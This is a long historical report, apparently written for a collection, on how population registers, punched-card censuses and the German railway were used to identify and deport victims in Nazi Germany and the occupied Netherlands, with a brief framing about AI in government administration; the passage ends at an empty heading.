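# How administrative systems were turned to mass atrocity, and what this means for AI in government

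## What repurposing means and how a record becomes a means of harm

Governments count the people they rule in censuses, enter their addresses in registers, issue them identity cards and keep files on their taxes and property. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how officials have misused population records, begins with the ordinary benefits of such records, including economic planning, allocating seats in parliament and controlling epidemics. Over the past two centuries, though, officials have also used them to find people whom their governments then interned, expelled or killed for belonging to a group. The best-known cases come from Europe under Nazi rule. Others include the expulsion of Native American nations in the nineteenth century, the American internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, and the genocide in Rwanda in 1994.

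State offices now use AI models for some of their reading, matching and drafting. A government that turned against part of its population would have those models as well as the files. How much difference the models would make depends partly on how much older administrative systems contributed to past atrocities, which is less clear than it seems.

### The terms

An administrative system is the set of records, machines, transport and staff that a state or company uses for routine work. Repurposing means using such a system for a task that its builders did not state or intend. The nearest scholarly term is "function creep". *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that transforms it imperceptibly and is therefore contestable. In a mild example from the AI Now Institute, a company installs a system to control who enters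 its grounds and later uses it to track attendance.

Records can be repurposed for persecution gradually, or within days when an army captures a registry office. Repurposing is not bad in itself. A health ministry, for example, repurposes the tax roll when it uses it to send vaccination letters.

Governments build some systems for persecution from the start, so no repurposing is needed. On 17 December 1941 the Romanian government ordered a special census of everyone with "Jewish blood", as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* records. Other systems have mixed origins. Between 1817 and 1868 the United States signed treaties with Native American nations that provided for censuses. Seltzer and Anderson list their uses as dividing land and annual payments fairly, allotting seats on tribal councils, and helping to plan removal and resettlement. Whether a system was repurposed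 or built for persecution matters for prevention, because restricting access to old data does little against a state that has the time and staff to compile a new list.

Atrocity here covers genocide, crimes against humanity, and the mass internment or expulsion of people for belonging to a group. Under the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, genocide consists of certain acts, including killing, by which the perpetrators mean to destroy all or part of a group defined by nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. This definition excludes political groups, as the United Nations' *Genocide Convention FactSheet* (2023) makes clear. It also excludes the internment of a minority without intent to destroy it. This report uses the wider term because the clerical work behind internment and extermination is often much the same, despite the enormous moral difference between them.

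An accurate, complete and quick register is useful to a tax office, and it would be useful to the police of a murderous government for the same reasons. Seltzer and Anderson found that in the twentieth-century cases they had studied, bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal seemed to explain officials' complicity better than ideology, patriotism and fear did. Several of these officials were respected heads of national statistical agencies.

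### The work that persecution requires

Persecuting a whole group takes at least five kinds of administrative work: defining the group, identifying its members, locating them, moving them and taking their property. *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), Hilberg's study of the German bureaucracy that carried out the Holocaust, follows a similar order, from definition through expropriation and concentration to killing. A critic in Reviews in History objects that Hilberg treats the process as a monolithic attack and generalises about Jewish councils that arose at different times and for different purposes. The order varied between countries, and mobile units often killed people near their homes without deporting them, so it seems safer not to treat the five kinds of work as a fixed sequence.

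Defining the group requires a rule that an official can apply to a stranger. The rule may take little account of how the victims see themselves. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that perpetrators often define a persecuted group by characteristics they perceive in it, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Introduction to the Definition of Genocide*. The wording of the rule determines which records become dangerous. If the rule is based on current membership of a religious community, officials can use the community's own list. The Romanian rule of 1941 was based on parents and grandparents, and a rule like that requires records of ancestry. This made church books useful to perpetrators. According to the museum, the Germans and their collaborators used parish records, among other sources, because converts from Judaism appeared in them.

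An office cannot dismiss, tax or deport a category of people until someone has told its clerks who belongs in that category. Hilberg writes that the first civil servant to define "non-Aryan" in an ordinance, early in 1933, sealed the fate of European Jewry. That is too strong if it means that a definition leads to murder, since many states define groups in law without killing their members, but it holds up better as a point about sequence.

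Identifying members means applying the rule to produce a list of names, and locating them means attaching a current address to each name. Addresses go out of date, so persecutors have often tried to stop people from moving. In occupied Poland, Hilberg reports, a decree of December 1939 forbade Jews to move house except within their locality, and another of January 1940 barred them from using the railways without authorisation. Visible marks can also replace a list. On 20 October 1944, Hungarian police in Budapest went to the doors marked with a star and by nightfall had taken away 22,000 men aged 16 to 60 who were fit for labour.

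Moving people requires vehicles, timetables, guards and somewhere to send them. When the Hungarian railways could no longer supply trains that autumn, the authorities marched their prisoners more than a hundred miles towards Austria without food, and many died on the way. The Hungarian leader, Ferenc Szálasi, stopped the marches in November, after about 30,000 of a planned 50,000 people had gone. The lack of transport reduced the number of people deported, but it may well have made the deportation deadlier for them. Records could also reduce the need for guards. German administrators kept a record of the relatives whom Jewish forced labourers had left behind, who were in effect hostages, so the camps needed few police. In Łódź, the administrators chose mainly heads of families for outside work.

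Taking property requires knowing who owns what, and then finding someone to run it. Romania expropriated Jewish farmland in October 1940 and Jewish real estate in March 1941, both through a new office in its Labour Ministry. Romania never passed a law to force the transfer of Jewish businesses. German observers remarked that the Romanians who acquired them seemed to have neither capital nor business sense.

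### Four ways to use a population data system

Seltzer and Anderson sort the uses of population data by how close each brings an official to a particular person. To illustrate, an invented town has 50,000 people in 20,000 households, and the government wants to seize 500 people, who live in 200 of those households.

Macrodata are counts for large areas such as provinces or big cities. A government that knows only how many members of the target group live in a province can make speeches about them, set a budget and estimate how many trains it will need, but it cannot find where any of them live. Seltzer and Anderson therefore consider such tables of limited value for operations but of real value for policy and propaganda. In their Soviet example, by 1937 Stalin apparently relied on other sources for names and used the census mainly for totals to help him judge policies, including forced migration.

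Mesodata are counts for areas small enough that the figures can guide action. A total for a small village may be enough to act on, while a large city needs figures by district or block. Suppose the invented town has 200 blocks of 100 households, and a census table places the whole target group in ten of those blocks. The police then have to search 1,000 households instead of 20,000. Confidentiality rules may not prevent this, because they usually protect only information about identifiable individuals, and the statistical office has released no names. American officials had block maps of this kind for Japanese Americans in 1942.

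Microdata are records about single, identifiable people. A card index that lists religion and address cuts the 20,000 visits to 200 and removes the need for anyone who knows the town. An army officer's memoir of 1901, quoted by Seltzer and Anderson, describes a similar use of records on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona. After a full census in 1884, the authorities gave each Native American recorded a brass tag, with a shape for the tribe, a letter for the band and a number for the person, and made every man wear his. The officer admitted that an American who tried to remember the names would soon be lost. With the tags and books, he could walk along a line of men in silence and pick out suspected deer poachers. Controlling a confined population is much less serious than killing it, but in both cases records can let officials identify people they don't know.

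Seltzer and Anderson's remaining category is the staff, services and expertise of the statistical office. In the invented town, this might be a registrar who knows that the index misses lodgers and that the tax roll lists them. The same official could also hold both a statistical and an administrative post. Francis Walker ran the American census of 1870 and, while clerks were still compiling the results, also served as commissioner of Indian affairs. He wanted to push Native Americans onto reservations, by force where necessary, and he argued for counting all of them in the census.

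The table adds one more invented assumption, that the police have ten squads and each visits twenty households a day.

| What the police have | Households to visit | Days needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No local information | 20,000 | 100 |
| Counts by block | 1,000 | 5 |
| Card index with religion and address | 200 | 1 |

The time an index saves matters more than the effort it saves. If a search takes a hundred days, word spreads and families hide, flee or find false papers, which they mostly cannot do in one day. The index also helps the police when they reach someone's door, because a frightened person may deny belonging to the group and a policeman without a card has no easy way to check.

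Still, a hundredfold saving is the most the index could achieve, because real police seldom start from nothing. They can use informers, neighbours, shop signs and places of worship to find people, so the index should always be compared with the next best method the persecutors had. If neighbours would have denounced 150 of the 200 households anyway, the index adds the other 50, plus whatever time it saves. Mistakes reduce its contribution further. If one address in ten is out of date, the police miss 20 households on the first day.

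### What to compare, and what to ask

Three features help to explain why some systems were easier to turn than others: design, access and institutions.

Design means what a system records and what it links. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that numbers and the systems that produce them are "morally neutral", and that everything depends on what people do with them. This is hard to reconcile with their own advice. They describe five types of safeguard, and the one they call ultimate is not to gather or keep data that ties a person to a vulnerable group. A column for religion makes it easier to target people by religion, whatever the motives of the person who added it. Leaving the column out has drawbacks too. In the United States and Britain, some of the strongest support for detailed ethnic categories has come from advocates for minorities, who want the figures as a basis for programmes against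 discrimination.

Access means who can query or seize the system. In Sri Lanka in 1983, anti-Tamil rioters apparently found their victims' homes and businesses using lists drawn from official voting and tax records, neither of which was a population register.

"Institutions" here means the people or bodies that can refuse, delay or review a use. An official who can only complain, however forcefully, is a weak check. In October 1941 the German district president at Łódź, Übelhör, protested to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, against a plan to send 20,000 more Jews and 5,000 Roma into the city's overcrowded ghetto. He cited housing, epidemics and war production. Himmler replied that Übelhör had forgotten he was addressing a superior, and the first trains arrived on 16 October.

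Whether an administrative system mattered in a given case depends on whether it was necessary to the harm, sped it up, or changed who was caught. The answers can differ within a single country. In October 1941, according to a German legation official, Romania was already driving 110,000 Jews out of Bukovina and Bessarabia to their deaths, two months before the government ordered its special census. Whatever lists the soldiers used, that census cannot have been necessary to those expulsions. A system that isn't necessary to the harm can still affect who survives. Jewish refugees in the occupied Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees had avoided registration.

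Seltzer and Anderson do not quite settle whether perpetrators need statistical data. At one point they call statistical systems and methods a necessary part of many large-scale abuses, where the perpetrators must "define, find, and attack" an initially dispersed population. Elsewhere they say only that perpetrators without the data would probably be less efficient, which might save lives. This weaker claim is easier to defend, though the stronger one is most convincing when the group is scattered and its members look and live like everyone else.

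### The registers that nobody misused

Much of the impression that registers lead to massacres comes from how researchers find the cases. Seltzer and Anderson began with known episodes of genocide and forced migration and looked for the data systems behind them. Six of their ten documented cases of misuse or attempted misuse belong to the Holocaust, which makes them closer to one event than to six independent ones. On a web page at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, they ask readers to send in information about other cases. Nobody makes a similar appeal for registers that harmed no one, and there must be a great many, since most countries have long recorded ethnicity or something like it. Seltzer and Anderson themselves caution that the cases studied so far may not be representative.

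The count could also be too low. Statistical agencies kept quiet about their pasts for decades, partly from ignorance and partly from fear that candour would make the public less willing to answer surveys. Seltzer and Anderson recommend looking for more cases in other places, including colonial Africa, Korea and Taiwan under Japanese occupation, and eastern Europe under Soviet domination, where the evidence of misuse is so far only suggestive. Successful resistance is probably under-reported too, because a registrar who deliberately loses a file has good reason to hide it.

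For both reasons, the known cases cannot show how likely a particular register is to be used in an atrocity. They are much better evidence of how the harm was carried out once a government had decided on it. Comparisons within a single case between people who were on the register and people who were not are least biased by how the cases came to light. However, people who stayed off a register may also have differed in other ways that helped them survive.

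## Germany, 1933 to 1945: censuses, punched cards and deportation trains

When the Nazis took power, Germany had a national statistical office with punched-card machines, police registers that recorded where residents lived, and a state railway, the Deutsche Reichsbahn, that routinely ran special trains. Historians agree that the railway helped carry out the Holocaust, but they disagree much more about the role of the censuses and the machines that processed them. Some of the best-known claims about that role go well beyond the evidence.

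### How a punched-card census worked

Herman Hollerith developed the punched-card method in the 1880s while working for the American census, and by the 1920s many western European countries had adopted it. Census-takers collected a form from each household. Clerks then turned the answers into numbers, and operators punched a card for each person. Each column on the card stood for a question, and the position of the hole in the column gave the answer. A 1933 photograph of German census workers, published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, shows a board with their instructions, under which a 3 in one column meant that the person was Jewish.

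The cards then went through a sorter, which read one column at a time and dropped each card into a pocket according to the hole in that column. A tabulator counted the cards and added up any figures punched into them. In the invented town of 50,000 people, a sorter handling 400 cards a minute, roughly the speed of machines at the time, would take about two hours to sort all the cards by religion. The cards of the 500 members of the target group would then be in a single pocket. Three more passes over those cards, one for each digit of the block number, would take about four minutes and allow a count for every block.

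If officials have only one question, searching paper forms is quicker than using machines, because someone has to punch the cards first. At 200 cards an hour, punching the town's 50,000 cards takes 250 hours. A clerk who goes through its 20,000 household forms at ten a minute, pulling out the relevant ones, finishes in 33 hours. The machines saved time when an office wanted many tables from the same cards, such as occupation by age and religion for every district. Even then the whole process was slow, and the German office did not finish evaluating the 1933 census until 1936.

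The machines were also poor at keeping track of people. Census cards normally held codes, so an official who wanted a name and a street had to go back to the paper form. When a family moved, someone would have had to find the old cards, punch new ones and refile them. Statistical offices had no reason to do this, because a census describes the population on a single day.

### From religion to grandparents

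The government had planned the census of 16 June 1933 for 1930 but postponed it during the economic crisis. The Weimar constitution expressly allowed a census question about religion, so that question was not a Nazi invention. But Achim Gercke, a Nazi genealogist, insisted that the form also include place of birth, to help with "population-biological questions". The company supplying the machines used cards with 60 columns instead of 45, and remarked that reasons of state might later require putting more of the household data on them.

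A census question about religion missed people who had converted to Christianity or left the Jewish community, though the race laws of 1935 defined many of them as Jews. The state could not observe "race" directly either. *Ideologie und Technik*, an essay on the history of nationality statistics, points out that not every contemporary meaning of people, nation and "race" could become data. The law therefore used the religion of a person's grandparents as a stand-in for "race".

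In July 1937 the Gestapo (the secret state police) and the SD (the intelligence service of the SS) met to discuss a complete register of Jews. Adolf Eichmann, who later organised the deportations, was present. The two agencies asked for a supplementary card in the next census on which people would have to state the religion of all four grandparents, with prison for false answers. The statistical office wanted a census mainly for economic planning and preparation for war, and had raised the registration of Jews only briefly. The 1939 census was therefore only partly a case of repurposing, because the police had helped to design the part most useful to them.

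The annexation of Austria delayed the census until 17 May 1939. People could seal the supplementary card in an envelope, which the head of the household had to hand over unopened. The envelope carried a promise that only the statistical office could open it.

Within Germany's borders of January 1938, the census counted 233,846 "full Jews", of whom 213,930 belonged to the Jewish religion. Asking about grandparents added about 20,000 people whom the 1933 question would have missed. It also identified nearly 85,000 others as partly Jewish by descent. In Austria it added another 12,600 "full Jews" to the 82,000 who professed the religion. The wording of the form could have made a difference for these people, at least, if the police obtained the answers.

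### What became of the supplementary cards

According to Jutta Wietog's 2001 study of the censuses under National Socialism, the statistical office was still evaluating the cards until March 1941 and gave out information only case by case. From April it sent the cards to local registration authorities, and from late 1941 they went on to the Reich Genealogical Office. Tracing the Past, an organisation that has published the cards online, also reports that by 1942 the genealogists held the cards for households with at least one Jewish grandparent, in a building the state had seized from Berlin's Jewish community. By the 1980s the cards were in an East German archive.

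The local authorities therefore had the cards when they would have been most dangerous, in the half-year before systematic deportations from Germany began in October 1941. Historians disagree about what the authorities did with them. Götz Aly argued that officials promptly copied the answers into the "ancestry" column of the police population registers. Saul Friedländer wrote that local police marked the census cards of Jews with a "J" and sent copies of the lists to the SD. Wietog rejected this account and suspected that the census had been confused with the *Volkskartei*, a separate card index of residents that the police set up soon afterward. She thought it unlikely that officials had used the census on a large scale to draw up deportation lists. Other scholars still consider it possible that officials cross-checked the census against the police registers.

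Kurt Horstmann, a department head at West Germany's statistical office, doubted that the answers reached the Gestapo before the end of 1941. He added that the SD could have found comparable information more easily in residence registers, civil registry records and wage-tax files. Horstmann had a professional interest in defending official statistics, but his argument that the SD had easier sources is good, and it would hold even if the cards had leaked.

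Another problem was that the addresses on the cards were 29 months old by October 1941. Many Jews had since emigrated, and *Deportations in the Nazi Era* (Borggräfe and Jah, 2023) describes how those who remained often had to live in "Jews' apartments" shared by several families. A Gestapo office that relied on the 1939 addresses would often have looked for people at the wrong address. If the cards did contribute, they probably did so by providing information about descent for people whose current addresses were already in the police register.

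### The other ways of finding people

German residents had to report a change of address to the police, which kept the residence registers reasonably current. The Jewish communities had lists of their own members. In July 1939 the government made nearly everyone whom its race laws defined as Jewish join a single body, the Reich Association of Jews in Germany, which then had to help prepare the deportations. These sources had much of the same information as the supplementary cards, and it was more up to date.

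| Source | Its addresses in October 1941 | Did it reveal Jewish descent outside the community? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census of 1933 | Eight years old | No |
| Supplementary cards of 1939 | Over two years old | Yes |
| Police residence registers | Mostly current | Only where officials had noted it |
| Lists from Jewish communities and the Reich Association | Mostly current | Largely, once membership was compulsory |
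| Church books | None | Yes, for converts |

Evidence from Vienna supports the same conclusion. In the autumn of 1939 the authorities, apparently under Eichmann's influence, forced the city's Jewish community to register Jews with their names, dates of birth and addresses. The authorities also made a special count of "non-believing" Jews. Gudrun Exner and Peter Schimany concluded that officials in Austria very probably did not use the census to compile transport lists, because they already had a newer list, made for their own purposes.

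The state made its victims do much of the identifying themselves. From August 1938, Jews whose first names were not recognisably Jewish had to add "Israel" or "Sara". From September 1941, everyone over the age of six whom the state classed as Jewish had to wear a yellow star, and from March 1942 they had to mark their homes with it too. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, many people obeyed orders to identify themselves because they feared the consequences of refusing.

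The state built a largely separate system for Sinti and Roma. The criminal police ran a central office for their persecution, which worked closely with a "racial hygiene" research unit under Robert Ritter at the health department. In October 1939 Himmler forbade Sinti and Roma to leave their places of residence, which kept their recorded addresses current. The criminal police later deported 22,600 Sinti and Roma from Germany and some occupied countries to Auschwitz-Birkenau.

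Once a list existed, several offices could use it. In May 1946 a team from a Jewish relief organisation found the Gestapo's transport lists for Berlin in the basement of a finance administration building. They contained the names, dates of birth and last addresses of about 49,000 deported Jews. As Borggräfe and Jah recount, finance officials had used the same lists to dispose of the property the deportees left behind.

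### The dispute over IBM

The machines came from Dehomag, a company founded in 1910 by a German salesman, Willy Heidinger, to license Hollerith's inventions. After the German hyperinflation, the American firm that became IBM owned 90 percent of Dehomag, according to the statistics magazine *Significance*. IBM's head, Thomas Watson, kept up the connection after 1933 and had tea with Hitler in Berlin in June 1937.

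In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that Hitler could not have killed as many people as he did without IBM's technical help. His case rests partly on IBM's business model. The company leased its machines instead of selling them, tailored each system to the customer, and was the only supplier of the cards. Such customers depend on continuing service, so the supplier keeps some influence and learns something about how the machines are used. Black also describes new investment in Germany under Watson, a subsidiary in occupied Poland that dealt with railway traffic, and punched-card departments in every concentration camp.

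IBM replied that most of its wartime documents had been lost or destroyed, and that there was no proof it had enabled the Holocaust. Courts have not settled whether it did. Lawyers dropped a suit against IBM in the United States in April 2001 because they feared it would delay payments to survivors from a German fund. A Roma organisation's suit in Switzerland failed in 2006 because too much time had passed.

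Reviewers were divided, often because they were judging different claims. Friedländer found Black convincing on IBM's pursuit of profit and Watson's indifference to the morality of the business. Richard Bernstein, in the New York Times, thought the book well documented but said Black had not shown that IBM bore a unique or decisive responsibility. A review in Times Higher Education called the book an example of "backshadowing", judging people in the past as though they should have known what was coming. That objection concerns Black's verdict on Watson and has little bearing on whether the machines helped the Nazis.

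*Hitler and IBM*, Frederick Allen's 2001 review of Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* for American Heritage, criticised the book's insinuating tone. It cited the line "IBM was born German", which Black supported with evidence that included Hollerith's parentage and a cat called Bismarck. Allen accepted that many camps used punched-card machines and that these helped to automate mass death, but noted that they were so scarce that one of the SS's main offices had none until 1943. Black responded in *Holocaust Revisionism?* that virtually everything Allen knew about the subject was second- or third-hand. Michael Thad Allen, a historian of the SS's slave-labour enterprises, also criticised the book.

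Specialists had argued about the question before Black made it famous. In *Locating the victim*, Luebke and Milton (1994) surveyed census-taking, tabulating machines and persecution in Nazi Germany. In 1997 Friedrich Kistermann published an article with almost the same title and the word "nonrole" in its subtitle. He examined the technology and the censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 in detail, aiming to rebut the view that German authorities had used the census results in the Holocaust.

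The documents support some of Black's claims much better than others. Dehomag's machines processed the 1933 census, and IBM profited from its business with the Nazi government. The SS also used the technology in the camps. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum dates its introduction at the camp headquarters to 1942 and says the SS used it to manage prisoners, mainly by occupation. If a factory needed tailors, the SS could look up which camps had them. This helped the SS exploit people it was working to death. But the museum also says that the SS used paper records to select the people it meant to kill, and rejects the popular claim that locating victims relied on modern technology.

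Black claims that the machine-processed census of 1933 raised the official estimate of Jews in Germany from about half a million to about two million, which is hard to believe. The census asked about religion, not descent, so it could not have revealed another million and a half people of Jewish descent. When the state did ask about descent in 1939, it found about 320,000 people within Germany's pre-1938 borders, including those it classed as partly Jewish. Adding the hundreds of thousands who had emigrated by then still leaves the total far short of two million.

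Punched-card machines probably gave officials better totals and saved them time compiling tables, but did little to help them find particular people. The deportations from Germany probably would not have failed without them.

### Ordering a train

Deporting people from Berlin or Vienna to occupied eastern Europe would have been much harder without the railway. Susanne Kill, who works with the historical collection of Deutsche Bahn, the Reichsbahn's successor, explains the procedure in a chapter of Borggräfe and Jah. Franz Novak was the transport officer in Eichmann's department of the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the security police. He arranged trains with Otto Stange, an official in the Transport Ministry's section for "mass transport". Regional operating offices then planned the trains under the same rules as charter trains, while the Gestapo drew up the passenger lists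 and brought people to the station.

The mass-transport section already had the experience and procedures it needed for deportation. During the 1930s the Reichsbahn had run special trains to the Nuremberg party rallies, a harvest festival near Hamelin and a gymnastics festival in Breslau, carrying millions of passengers in all. Paul Schnell, who joined the section in 1936, described in a transport journal in 1938 how the service worked. On 18 October 1941 the first of the systematic transports from Berlin took 1,091 people to the ghetto in Łódź in ordinary third-class carriages. A month later, train Da 32 took 1,012 people from Nuremberg to Riga.

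In July 1941 the ministry issued a decree naming twelve bodies that could order special trains, including Himmler's office, the head of the security police, the Labour Minister and the "charitable ambulance" company that took psychiatric patients to be killed. The decree also set a minimum number of passengers and a price. It was partly intended to stop local Gestapo and SS offices from interfering with railway operations. These restrictions protected the Reichsbahn's timetable and finances, but once an authorised office had placed an order, it needed no further approval.

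By then the railway had little independence left. A 1937 law had formally put it under government control, and its head office had become a department of the Transport Ministry. Kill suggests that this made the Wannsee Conference of January 1942 unnecessary as far as the railway was concerned. The meeting was intended partly to make other ministries share responsibility for the murder of Europe's Jews, but its participants already assumed that trains would be available.

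### Fares and bills

The Reichsbahn charged passenger fares for deportees. According to Hilberg's reconstruction of the tariff, the basic rate was the third-class fare of four pfennigs per kilometre. The fare was halved for children under ten and for groups of at least 400, and children under four travelled free. At the group rate, transporting 1,000 adults 500 kilometres cost 10,000 Reichsmarks. For journeys across borders, the official travel agency, Mitteleuropäisches Reisebüro, collected the money and divided it among the national railways, as it had done for tourists.

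The victims paid much of the cost of their deportation themselves. The Reich Association had to open a special account, "W", for "donations" from those about to be deported. The money was supposedly for their care, but it covered transport and enriched the state. The account was set up partly because the security police did not trust its own men, who might pocket cash collected at the station. Jews also had to pay 50 marks to have the word "evacuated" stamped on their identity cards.

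Whether the railway made a profit is less clear. The historian Christopher Browning described the business with the SS as very profitable, but Kill finds that too few invoices survive to show how much money came in. The Reichsbahn's statistics for 1942 list only 3.8 million marks, or 0.04 percent, under special trains for individual customers. The SS could order trains on credit, and government bodies did not pay reliably. After the war, the railway's accounts for the American and British zones still showed nearly 570 million marks in claims on the state, the army, the Nazi party and other doubtful debtors. Money does not seem to have been a strong motive, at least for the railway as a whole.

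Alfred Mierzejewski, in a history of the Reichsbahn, found that the deportations posed no operational challenge compared with the railway's total wartime traffic. This makes it implausible that railwaymen saved many people by being slow or inefficient. Officials still insisted on using rolling stock economically, even when this meant forcing 5,000 people into a train of no more than 60 cars, or more than 80 people per car.

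Hilberg saw this as a typical case of divided labour, in which each office handled its own small piece. Kill adds that the work could seem lawful to officials because they had translated the deportations into a procedure they knew, with an authorised customer, a timetable and a bill. The surviving ministry files and the minutes of the operating offices contain no hint that anyone objected. Some officials may have had qualms, since people under a dictatorship have good reason not to write them down, but the lack of recorded objections suggests that the procedure gave them no occasion to raise any. Ignorance is a weaker excuse than a belief that the work was lawful, particularly for staff who scheduled full trains to small places in Poland and empty ones back.

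### The speed of killing in 1942

On 28 July 1942 Albert Ganzenmüller, the state secretary in the Transport Ministry, told Himmler's staff that a train carrying 5,000 Jews had been leaving Warsaw for Treblinka, in occupied Poland, every day since 22 July.

In *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019), the mathematician Lewi Stone used transport records to estimate the overall rate of killing. His main data came from the historian Yitzhak Arad, who had compiled records of 480 deportations from 393 Polish towns and ghettos to the death camps at Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka. Guards at these camps killed almost everyone soon after arrival, so Stone used the number of deportees on a given date to approximate the number of deaths. He found that the Nazis murdered more than 1.47 million Jews during a surge of about 100 days from August to October 1942, including those killed outside the three camps. That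 is roughly 14,700 people a day, and over a quarter of all the Jews killed in the war. The killing then slowed, which Stone attributed largely to the small number of Jews still alive within the Nazis' reach.

Many of Arad's passenger numbers are estimates, so the rate for any single week is uncertain, but the surge is too large to result from rounding. Trains made it possible to kill people at this speed in a few fixed places with a fairly small staff.

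Punched cards and census forms played almost no part in the deportation of Polish Jews. The Germans had already forced most of them into ghettos, where the police could surround a district and empty it street by street. Because these Jews no longer lived scattered among the rest of the population, the police had little need for an index of addresses.

### Killing without registers or trains

Only about half of the Jews murdered in the Holocaust had first travelled by train from their homes to ghettos and camps in the east, according to Jah. Most of the others were shot or died of hunger and disease in the ghettos. In the summer of 1941, mobile units known as Einsatzgruppen followed the German army into the Soviet Union and began killing local Jews and Roma. The killings in Kyiv that September required little administrative machinery. The occupiers put up posters ordering the city's Jews to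 assemble at a street corner, and over the next two days, by their own count, they shot 33,771 people at the Babi Yar ravine.

Two conditions made this possible. First, many of the victims were easy to find. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that about 4.5 million of the six million lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, many of them in mostly Jewish communities. Local people often pointed out the rest. Second, the killers had less need to hide what they were doing from the neighbours than in Berlin or Amsterdam. Transport could be just as improvised. When Romania deported about 25,000 Roma to Transnistria in 1942, some had to travel in their own horse-drawn carts.

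Local police in the East also compiled registries of Jews, and in Poland the Germans deported Jews by rail after concentrating them in ghettos. But the killings in the East limit how much of the Holocaust can be attributed to the German census. The 1939 count found about 330,000 "full Jews" in Germany and Austria together, and many of them escaped abroad. Even if the supplementary cards had led to the deaths of all the rest, well over nine in ten of the Holocaust's Jewish victims would have died without filling one in.

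## Occupied western Europe, 1940 to 1944: how much the registers mattered

The effect of a population register is better studied in western Europe than in Poland or the Soviet Union, because most Jews in western Europe lived among non-Jewish neighbours and the occupiers needed some way of finding them. Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and France on 10 May 1940, and large-scale deportations from all three began in the summer of 1942. Yet Jews in the Netherlands were about three times as likely to die as Jews in France.

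Seltzer and Anderson give death rates of 73 percent for the Netherlands, 40 percent for Belgium and 25 percent for France. Newer figures from the historians Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, hardly change this comparison. Their Dutch total of about 104,000 deaths is slightly above the usual 102,000 because it includes suicides, deaths in camps and prisons inside the country, and people who died in hiding or trying to escape.

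| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jews at the start of the occupation | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Deaths | 104,000 (74%) | over 25,000 (38%) | 80,000 (25%) |
| Occupation regime | Civilian, with strong SS influence | Military | Military in the north, French government at Vichy in the south |
| Deportees arrested by the country's own police | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |

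The Netherlands also had very thorough population records, and many historians have thought the two were connected. In a 1989 article comparing the three countries, J. C. H. Blom gave particular weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, with its almost complete registration of residents and its identity cards.

### "Paper people" and the identity card

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. Clerks entered every birth, marriage, death and change of address as it happened. H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistical office, and Jacob Lentz, his inspector of population registers, modernised the system in the 1930s with a card for each person. In *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, Methorst and Lentz (1936) described the system to German statisticians as a collection of "paper people", who stood in for the real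 ones whenever the authorities wanted information. Two years later Methorst wrote that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal administration and help social research.

Dutch municipal records commonly gave a person's religion, which made them easy to repurpose. But Methorst and Lentz note that Belgium had kept a register since 1847, three years longer than the Netherlands. Belgian Jews died at about half the rate of Dutch Jews.

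The identity card, by contrast, was a tool of the occupation from the start. Before the war, Dutch people could choose whether to apply for identity papers, but in October 1940 the German authorities ordered everyone over 14 to have a card, which Lentz designed. According to DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*, experts in Germany thought it considerably harder to forge than the German one. Lentz used a purple ink for the background pattern that became invisible under a quartz lamp, so the lamp would expose a copy made in ordinary ink. The printed text was very sensitive to acetone, which made it risky to wash out an entry and write in a new one. The card also had a photograph, a signature and a print of the right index finger, so using someone else's was dangerous. A card from August 1941 in Kenyon College's collection also has three watermarks.

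The best protection against forgery was a file in The Hague. Lentz's inspectorate kept a receipt there for every card issued, with the holder's photograph and signature, as Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers* describes. Police who doubted a card could check it against the receipt, so even a perfect forgery would fail unless someone had also put a false receipt in the file.

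Municipalities issued the cards from April 1941. From January 1942 everyone had to carry one at all times, and the cards of Jews had a large black "J".

### The registration of 1941

In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi who governed the occupied Netherlands, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. In Amsterdam people collected a form in alphabetical order by surname during February and returned it in March or early April. On it they stated their religion and that of their spouses and grandparents. Clerks compared the answers with the population register, wrote a "J" on the person's card and attached a metal clip or other marker to make it stand out.

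Nationally, 160,820 people registered, and the Germans classed 140,001 of them as "full Jews". As far as historians know, hardly anyone refused. Tammes (2017) points out in *Surviving the Holocaust* that most registrants' acquaintances already knew they were Jewish, and that the municipality often had their religion on file. Registrants also could hardly have foreseen what the Germans would do with the answers. The old register therefore helped the Germans by making false answers easier to detect and by supplying addresses that clerks kept current.

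The municipalities sent the forms to The Hague, where Lentz's office produced a card index of Jews in two copies, one of them for the German agency that selected people for deportation. The Jewish Council, a body the Germans had imposed on the Jewish population, had to lend 25 typists. The work still took months, and the German security police did not want to wait. From January 1941 they ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over lists of their Jewish residents, and they asked for new lists in 1942. Local clerks could evidently produce these lists without the central index.

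Lentz was more zealous than his orders seem to have required. In November 1941 he told municipalities never to change the "J" on anyone's record without his written permission, and asked them to report any changes they had already made. The collector who supplied this letter to Kenyon College says that a 1942 report by Lentz led to "dot maps" showing where Jews lived, which the SS used for its transport lists. As mesodata, such maps would have been more useful for deciding which streets to close off than for compiling a list of names.

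### Refugees who were on the list

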